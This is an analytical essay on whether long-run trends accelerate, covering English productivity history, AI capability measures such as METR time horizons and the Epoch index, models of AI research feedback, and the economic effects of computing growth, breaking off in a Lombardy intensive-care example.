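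When more people work the same land, each extra worker produces less and earns less. Economists measured the strength of this effect using the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave $\alpha=0.70$, meaning that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. They could then use that number to work out productivity in every decade.

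They found no growth before 1600. Wages rose when plague cut the population and fell as it recovered, and by 1630 both wages and population in England were almost back to their 1300 levels. After that, both began to rise. The most likely date for the break is 1600, though the model gives only a 59% chance that it came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680.

How much growth sped up again after 1810 depends on how the model treats land.

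| Model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, importance of land falling | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Steam engines burned coal, so the economy needed less land for energy, and their measure of land's importance fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. Population growth then held back output per worker less than before. In this version, much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from this reduced dependence on land, and less from faster productivity growth. All three versions show the break in output, but the increase in productivity growth could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points a decade.

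Other historians disagree about the earlier period. The economic historian Gregory Clark's estimates put English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow, steady growth in income per person from 1270. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of their difference with Clark to an error in his best-known series. But the margin of error on their own estimate of zero productivity growth includes the roughly 0.4% a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. They also built in a break at 1810 and allowed one earlier break, so their method can estimate when growth changed but can't show that it changed in steps.

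World growth has clearly risen since 1500, and English growth since about 1600, but we can't yet tell from the records whether the rise came in a few abrupt changes or as a gradual acceleration over two or three centuries. Even a sudden break would have been hard to see at the time. In 1590 an English forecaster with these records would have had 340 years of data without productivity growth, a longer steady run than America has now. In the simplest of the three models, productivity grew about 4% a decade after 1600, and temporary ups and downs were just as large, so the forecaster would have needed about a generation of new data to tell that the old trend was over.

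## Whether AI progress is following a straight line or bending

New AI models appear every few weeks, so a forecaster doesn't have to wait a generation to learn whether an old trend is over. But capability is hard to measure, because nobody can count it the way a census counts people. Steady progress is a straight line on a log scale for one of the two best-known measures, and on a linear scale for the other.

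### Two measures of progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It starts by timing skilled people on each task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe the original study, in which METR tried 28 models on 170 tasks. These ranged from small steps in software work to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve to the success rate $p$ on tasks that take a person time $t$:

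$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t=h$ the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the model completes a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its horizon, and a fifth of those four times as long.

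METR then plots the horizons on a log scale against the models' release dates. In the original study, the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every seven months since 2019.

The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most tests of AI are useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 such tests into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that model $m$ scores

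$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

on test $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. The fit uses no dates, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise smoothly over time.

The two formulas are nearly the same. Epoch's uses capability where METR's uses the logarithm of the horizon, and difficulty where METR's uses the logarithm of human working time. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch infers it from which models succeed. Since Epoch's index behaves like a logarithm, adding a fixed amount to it corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor.

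Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a test with $\alpha_b=1$, a year's progress would multiply the odds of success by 1.7 and take a model from 50% to 63%. They also fitted a conversion between the two measures,

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}\ \text{minutes},$$

which accounts for 85% of the variation in the log horizons. A gain of 0.55 units then multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and implies a doubling time of 4.1 months, well short of METR's seven. The ends of the interval give 5.0 and 3.4 months.

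### When does the count begin?

METR's seven-month doubling time is an average over several years. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three doubling times, which differ by starting year. In that revision, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. The table's last column extends each trend from GPT-5's horizon until it reaches 167 hours, a working month.

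| Count begins | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | December 2026 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by more than a year and a half. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a third of a doubling, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days at most.

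If the growth rate had never changed, all three rows would agree apart from noise. Their disagreement is evidence of an upward bend, but only weak evidence about its shape. A trend break early in 2024 or a gradual acceleration would produce this pattern. A single jump between two stretches of equal slope would too, because a line fitted across the jump is steeper than either stretch.

Epoch prefers the first explanation. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score on its index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. It also reported results above the earlier trend on the institute's own hacking tasks. These three findings aren't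 independent confirmations, because they come from tests of largely the same models.

Ho and colleagues published scores for individual models, which show the bend in more detail. The last column of the table below gives the average yearly gain from each model to GPT-5, which scored 2.65.

| Starting model | Released | Score | Gain per year up to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 0.44 |
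| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 0.74 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.55 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.45 |

The pace seems to quicken as the starting date moves from 2023 to June 2024, then drops back for later dates. This is mostly because the best score rose by only 0.17 units in the fourteen months after GPT-4, but by 0.35 in twelve weeks in the summer of 2024, which is more than six months of normal progress. The summer rise came with o1-mini, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering. Starting just before that jump gives a rate more than a third higher than starting just after it. The jump doesn't explain everything, because gains after o1-mini were still faster than those between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would be unwise to read more into the pattern, since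 there are so few models and the rates use only the endpoints.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason to expect a jump. AI companies first train a model to predict text, then train it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. For years they used far more computing power on the first stage. Once they started scaling up the second, its computing power could grow much faster than the total until it caught up with the first stage's, and then only as fast as the total. If this is right, the recent acceleration put progress less than a year ahead of the old line, and the old slope will return. The post is speculative, but its prediction can be distinguished from Epoch's, because the gap between new scores and the old line stays the same after a jump but keeps widening after a trend break.

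Later scores support the trend break. On Epoch's published index, which uses larger units, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 15 Epoch estimated for the faster period and roughly double the earlier pace.

### An S-curve through the same points

METR considered an S-curve for its data and reported that the inflection point would lie far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025.

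METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Overestimating a 100-minute horizon by 10% then adds 100 to the total error, while overestimating a one-minute horizon by a factor of two adds 1, so their fit depends almost entirely on the most recent models. On a linear scale, those models' horizons had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, and the middle of an S-curve also looks nearly straight.

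The paper also offers a theory of why growth might have looked exponential until now. It treats a model's horizon as the product of a base ability $b$ and a contribution from reasoning $r$:

$$h = \gamma_1\,b\,(1+\gamma_2\,r).$$

$b$ and $r$ each follow an S-curve over time, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $r$ is zero for models that don't reason. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, as reasoning models were arriving, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this view, the exponential was two successive S-curves, and it will end unless someone finds a third. Kurzweil would agree about the successive S-curves but would expect a third to arrive.

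Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. With $\sigma_i$ as the share of its ceiling that factor $i$ has reached, this gives

$$\text{growth rate} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\sigma_i),$$

in units where each factor starts at a growth rate of 1. Every term falls as time passes, so the total drops from $k$ towards zero and never rises. The simplified version can produce a long stretch that resembles an exponential, but it cannot produce the upward bend that METR and Epoch reported. The fitted version can, because of the 1 inside the bracket. While $r$ is tiny, reasoning adds almost nothing to the growth rate, and then it adds a lot for a while.

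The paper tests the curves by comparing how closely each passes through the points used to fit it. With horizons measured in minutes, the typical miss is 5 minutes for the simple S-curve, 14 for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. These figures are weak evidence about which curve is better, because the S-curve was fitted to minimise this kind of error and METR's curve wasn't. In the same table, a two-part model made of exponentials misses by 54 minutes, three times as much as the single exponential, although it could match the single exponential almost exactly with $\gamma_2$ near zero. It did worse only because it, too, was fitted to a different target. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

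New models were a better test of the simple S-curve, and it failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, the ceiling must be less than twice GPT-5's horizon. Even the 214 minutes in METR's January revision, which is higher than the earlier figure, puts the ceiling at about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

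The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then levels off. That trend, extended from GPT-5, reaches only about 6.5 hours in February 2026, so both forecasts were too low by nearly half. METR's chart can't show whether the horizon then levelled off. METR put Anthropic's next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (November 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

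Epoch's index had not flattened by September, but three months after its inflection point an S-curve is still rising at almost its top speed.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Progress can speed up and still follow a straight line if the slope rises once and then stays constant. Those who predict runaway AI progress claim that the slope will keep rising, because AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves them. The economic models describe the same feedback in the world economy.

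Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when such feedback can sustain itself. If $A$ is the level of AI technology and $R$ the amount of research done, the growth rate of $A$ is

$$g_A = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ only sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The term $A^{-\beta}$ represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with METR's.) With a fixed research effort, growth therefore slows down. But if better AI raises research output in proportion to $A^{\rho}$, then

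$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda\rho-\beta},$$

and the growth rate rises with the level only if $\lambda\rho$ is greater than $\beta$.

The answer therefore depends on $\rho$, the strength of the feedback. Most earlier models treated research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips does on those tasks.

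Neither automating more tasks nor adding chips is enough by itself. If AI can do half of the tasks and has unlimited chips, people still have to do the other half. Because the tasks depend on each other, research can then rise at most about sixfold, using Tadepalli's value for that dependence. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI can do nearly every task but the available chips supply only as much work as the human staff, total research at most doubles. Learning more tasks doesn't raise that limit, because the same chips are spread over more tasks.

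The weaker of the two therefore determines the pace. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles once. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the feedback sustained itself in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ tenfold, and this input accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred 85% of the time in the fastest fifth.

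Even if the efficiency return is 1.07, the feedback is weak at first. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%, so the growth rate would take about 14 doublings to double. Mathematically, the model would still reach infinity in a finite time. The model also has important omissions. It holds the number of chips fixed and leaves out the computing power that companies need to train models and run experiments, which could become a bottleneck. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, including the doubling times of four to seven months, and it is disputed whether that trend has bent.

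The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he and Tadepalli mean the same thing by strength, his estimate puts the return between 0.1 and 0.2, below the bottom of Tadepalli's interval. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and in September 2026 he saw no sign that the pace was still rising.

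He was right on Epoch's public index, because the rate had stayed near its 2024 value. Feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth should have made the rate rise again.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists others who share his doubts. Theo Jaffee noted that, according to OpenAI's own data, AI could not yet fully automate even small research tasks. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but found that each further step requires more research spending than the last. The acceleration therefore depends on rising budgets, which have a ceiling.

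### A second bend, inside one company

Six weeks after Naam's article, METR published evidence that the rate had risen again, at least at Anthropic. METR staff had worked there for eleven weeks, with access to scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

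The comparison period began in March 2024, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Epoch dates its own trend break to almost exactly the same time, so METR's finding is a second increase on top of the first. A pace that doubles twice in two and a half years begins to look more like feedback than a one-time increase.

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR describes its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI as a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't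 check the reasoning. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the evidence could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Other figures from the company are larger but less useful to a forecaster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts the code each engineer adds per day. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, when it reached eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the changes in 2025 and 2026 "inflection points", although both are upward breaks in the trend, and concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model estimated their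 own speedup at about twelvefold. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

The apparent bend may come from one unusual model. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, was a large jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post analysing that jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its own trend would predict, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. The post also says Anthropic may tune its models to the tests in its own index. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after.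 He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep climbing steeply after the step. Checking the rate of progress after the step is the right way to tell a jump from a trend break, but the evidence here is three or four models whose scores only Anthropic and METR have seen in full.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

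As in the two-sector economy, an industry's growth can accelerate without any company in it growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds this pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

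Something similar can happen to a chart of the best AI models. If one company starts behind but improves faster, the chart follows the slower company's line until the two lines cross, then follows the faster company's. The chart bends sharply where they cross, even though each company has improved at a constant pace. Plotting each company separately would reveal this. METR's study of Anthropic avoids the problem because it compares the company with its own past.

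### How soon a doubled pace would show

Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Such a warning is useful only if people can detect a change of pace soon after it begins.

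Ho and colleagues report that their index can detect rapid accelerations, and their figures show roughly what this requires. If progress doubles from 0.55 to 1.10 units a year, then after $t$ years the best score is $0.55\,t$ above the old line. After three months that is 0.14 units, the same as the difference between o3 and GPT-5. Nobody would declare a new era on the strength of one such gap, because individual models also land above or below the line by chance. If $s$ is the usual size of that scatter and an analyst waits for a model to stand $2s$ above the old line, the wait is

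$$t = \frac{2s}{0.55}\ \text{years}.$$

| Scatter of individual models | Wait before a doubled pace stands out |
|---|---|
| 0.05 units | 2 months |
| 0.10 units | 4 months |
| 0.20 units | 9 months |

Doubling the scatter doubles the wait. Averaging several models shortens the wait, but only if their errors are independent, which may not be true if one company trained all the models. A smaller change also takes longer to detect. If the pace rose by 40% instead of doubling, each wait in the table would be two and a half times as long.

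Forecasters outside the companies face a further delay. One model in METR's study finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in November, so anyone relying on public scores was at least three months behind before the statistical wait began.

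## How much a doubling matters

A forecaster can't tell from METR's or Epoch's charts how much a given improvement in AI will change the world. Kurzweil replied to Kelly that steady doublings become transformative once they are large in absolute terms. Whether he was right depends on the shape of a second curve, which links a quantity to its effects and which he did not specify. Depending on that shape, late doublings may matter far more than early ones, just as much, or hardly at all.

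### Ten doublings and four kinds of effect

Suppose again that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles ten times, to 1,024. If the quantity is the number of flats a landlord owns, the rent rises in proportion, and the tenth doubling adds 512 times as much rent as the first.

Doubling the number of words in a dictionary adds only one step to the search for a word, if the reader opens the book in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the word, and repeats. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of words, so going from 512 words to 1,024 adds one step, just as going from one word to two does.

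If a quantity that starts at 1 and keeps doubling is the number of electric cars on an island with 1,000 petrol cars, the petrol station's owner cares about the electric cars' share of the traffic. If it is the weight in tonnes on a bridge that can carry 500, the bridge holds for eight doublings and collapses during the ninth.

| Doublings so far | Quantity | Rent, as % of final rent | Search steps, as % of final number | Electric share of cars | Bridge |
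|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | stands |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 40% | 1.6% | stands |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5% | 70% | 11% | stands |
| 8 | 256 | 25% | 80% | 20% | stands |
| 9 | 512 | 50% | 90% | 34% | falls |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 51% | |

The same smooth curve affects the rent explosively, the search steadily and the bridge suddenly. The rent and the share of cars look almost the same for the first seven doublings, then separate because a share can't pass 100%. A share gains most from the doubling that takes it from 41% to 59%. Each later doubling adds less to the share, however large the doubling is in absolute terms.

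Kurzweil's claim is clearly true of the rent example and false of the search example. Economic growth is harder to judge because it depends on shares, which can rise or fall.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, asked whether anyone should have expected to see it there. They used growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output among the inputs that produced it:

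$$g_Y = s_C\,g_C + s_K\,g_K + s_L\,g_L + \text{productivity growth}.$$

Here $g_C$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of computers, other capital and labour, and each $s$ is the share of national income that goes to the corresponding input. An input's contribution to growth is its share multiplied by its growth rate. If computers earn 1% of income and their number grows by 30%, this adds 0.3% to output.

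Nobody reports the income that computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. Between 1970 and 1992, a dollar's worth of computers had to earn about 37 cents a year. Twelve cents gave the owner the same return as any other investment, and the rest made up for the value the machine lost as better ones appeared. Other equipment and buildings had to earn only 15 cents per dollar.

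*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) repeated the exercise with newer data and a slightly different measure of the stock, so the periods in the table overlap.

| Period | Study | Computers' share of income | Growth of computer stock per year | Contribution to output growth, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 1994 | 0.3% | 27.8% | 0.09 |
| 1980–92 | 1994 | 0.9% | 27.4% | 0.21 |
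| 1974–90 | 2000 | 1.0% | 31.4% | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 2000 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 2000 | 1.8% | 36.0% | 0.62 |

The top two rows are close to a controlled test of Kurzweil's claim. Computers multiplied at the same pace in both periods, but their contribution more than doubled because they had become a larger part of the economy. Even so, 0.21 points is small compared with total output growth of 2.27% a year.

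The result holds under generous assumptions. Some economists thought computers earned far more than other investments, or that one company's computers made other companies more productive. When Oliner and Sichel put the highest of these estimates into their formula, the contribution was still less than 0.4 points a year. Their basic estimate for 1970 to 1992 was 0.16 points, or 0.06 after deducting the cost of replacing obsolete machines.

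In 1994 they also forecast that rapid growth in computer purchases would probably not raise output growth much, because computers would remain a small share of the capital stock. They had to revise that forecast within a few years. Output per hour had grown by 1.6% a year in the early 1990s and grew by 2.7% a year from 1996 to 1999. They later estimated that the use of information technology and more efficient production of computers explained about two-thirds of the increase.

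Most of this increase came from a break in the trend, although it looks like the effect of Kurzweil's late doublings. Companies had doubled the pace at which they added computing power, while computers' share of income rose only from 1.4% to 1.8%. With the old growth rate, the larger share would have raised computers' contribution from about 0.25 points to 0.32. With the old share, the faster growth in the stock of computers would have raised it to 0.50. A forecaster who had extended the smooth curve of the early 1990s would have missed most of the increase.

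A sector with a tiny share of output can also matter if it improves fast enough. Semiconductors made up only 0.9% of business output in the late 1990s, but the efficiency of making them rose 45% a year, which added about 0.4 percentage points to growth.

Economists disagreed about these contributions even in hindsight. Karl Whelan put the contribution of computer hardware at 0.82 percentage points a year for 1996 to 1998, while Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh put it at 0.36. Michael Kiley estimated that hardware had reduced growth by about a quarter of a point a year since 1985, because installing new machines disrupts a company's work. Oliner and Sichel thought that Kiley had exaggerated the disruption, but conceded that their own figure could be too low by one or two tenths of a point.

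### Why nine doublings barely changed the share

Between 1970 and 1993 the stock of business computers, adjusted for quality, grew about 550-fold, or a little over nine doublings. Over the same period, computers' share of the value of all business equipment and buildings rose from 0.8% to 2.0%.

On the island, electric cars' share would have risen from 0.1% to about a third. The difference is that each car counts as one car however many there are, whereas the price of a given amount of computing fell by 11% to 19% a year. The total value of computing, which is quantity times price, therefore grew much less than the quantity did.

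Valuing computers at constant prices doesn't solve the problem, because their share still depends on the unit, as the knee does. At 1987 prices, computers made up 17.8% of business investment in 1993, compared with 7.6% at the prices companies actually paid. Oliner and Sichel point out that an analyst can get almost any share at constant prices by choosing a suitable base year.

Whether the share rises or falls depends on how buyers respond. If the price of computing halves and companies buy more than twice as much, they spend more on it and its share rises. If they buy less than twice as much, its share falls, even though they have more computing. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage change in the relative amounts companies use when relative prices change by 1%.

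Suppose an input $x$ starts with 10% of income, everything else stays fixed, and output is

$$Y = \left(0.1\,x^{\rho}+0.9\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, this formula becomes $Y=x^{0.1}$. The table shows what ten doublings of the input do to output.

| $\sigma$ | Gain from first doubling | Gain from tenth doubling | Output after ten doublings | Input's final share |
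|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.01% | 1.11 times | 0.01% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 2 times | 10% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 68% | 17 times | 78% |

Kurzweil's claim holds in the bottom row, where the input can replace the others and each doubling matters more than the last. In the top row it can't replace them, each doubling matters less, and even an infinite supply would raise output by only 11%. The first doubling produces such similar gains in both rows that forecasters can learn little from early experience about which row the economy is in.

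The economist William Baumol worked out a version of the top row in the 1960s. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains it using an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information becomes cheap. If people don't buy enough extra information to offset its lower price, most of their spending moves to handicrafts, and overall growth slows towards the rate in handicrafts.

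Nordhaus checked this against American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six information sectors, including telecommunications and internet services, gained share as their prices fell.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

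In Nordhaus's model, spending patterns alone can't produce a singularity, but production can if information technology replaces workers easily enough for growth to speed itself up. He simulated an economy with $\sigma = 1.25$ in which capital improved by 10% a year, and growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

He then looked for signs of this in American data up to about 2014. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulated economy reached when capital's share of income passed 80%.

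| If a singularity is coming | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital should easily replace labour | $\sigma$ close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth should be rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income should be rising | It had gained almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital should grow ever faster than output | It had grown slightly slower than output since 1960 | Negative |
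| Information should be a rising share of capital | It was, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Industries outside information technology should show hidden gains | No broad improvement | Negative |

He extended the two positive trends and estimated that the singularity was at least 100 years away. Using capital's share alone, he estimated it would come around 2100, give or take 20 years.

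The six tests don't deserve equal weight. In Nordhaus's model, information's share rises first and causes growth to speed up, so a forecaster should look at the shares for early warning. Flat productivity in 2014 is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration. The shares had been moving in the direction the model predicts before an acceleration, though Nordhaus admitted that nobody understood why capital's share had risen, and some economists suspected that housing or data errors explained the rise.

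The best evidence against an approaching singularity came from computers. Nordhaus noticed that the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces the share of income that goes to computers in American business. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power kept multiplying. Since 2000, computing has behaved more like the top row of the table than the bottom one.

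### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, explains the falling share by comparing production to a chain. He notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

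Jones and Tonetti build this into a model in which every product requires many tasks. Either a machine or a person can do each task, but no task can make up for a missing one. They set $\sigma$ between tasks at 0.3, below the value in the top row above. Even if every task but one had unlimited output, the remaining task would limit total output.

In this model, a doubling of computing power matters little if people use it for the same tasks as before. Growth comes mostly from giving machines new tasks, since machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of the growth in overall efficiency up to 2023 would not have happened.

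Their estimate depends on the date each task was automated, which they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement" and mark the draft as preliminary. The exact percentage may change, but the argument doesn't depend on it being as high as 87%.

The model also gives a simple rule for how much automation can achieve. Suppose machines do a fraction $\beta$ of the tasks perfectly and at no cost, people do the rest, and all tasks are equally hard for people. The workers who used to do the automated tasks can help with the remaining ones, so output rises by a factor of

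$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, automating half the tasks raises output 2.7-fold, automating 90% raises it 27-fold, and automating 99% raises it 720-fold. Tadepalli's limits for AI research, sixfold and 370-fold, fit the same formula with a $\sigma$ of about 0.6.

Under the formula, steady automation leads to explosive growth as machines take over the last tasks. If machines took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, output would rise by 1.4% in the first year and by 2.9% in the fifty-first. In the year the human share fell from 2% to 1%, output would rise 2.7-fold.

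Real machines are neither perfect nor free, so Jones and Tonetti's projections are slower. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines take over the last human tasks. Jones therefore expects AI's effect on growth to be modest in the medium term. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds his reasons strong. It also stresses that Jones accepts that AI itself will keep improving very rapidly.

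Others accept that weak links limit growth but dispute the timetable. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. The dispute is about how fast $\beta$ will rise, which the past growth of computing power can't settle.

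### Lombardy's intensive-care beds

A steady doubling can be as dangerous as Kurzweil suggests when its effects depend on a threshold. Before the coronavirus epidemic, the Italian region of Lombardy had about 720 intensive-care beds. Patients normally occupied 85 to 90% of them in winter, which left roughly 70 to 110 free.

| Date in 2020 | Confirmed cases | Coronavirus patients in intensive care |
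|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 240 | 25 |
| 1 March | 984 | 106 |
| 7 March | 3,420 | 359 |
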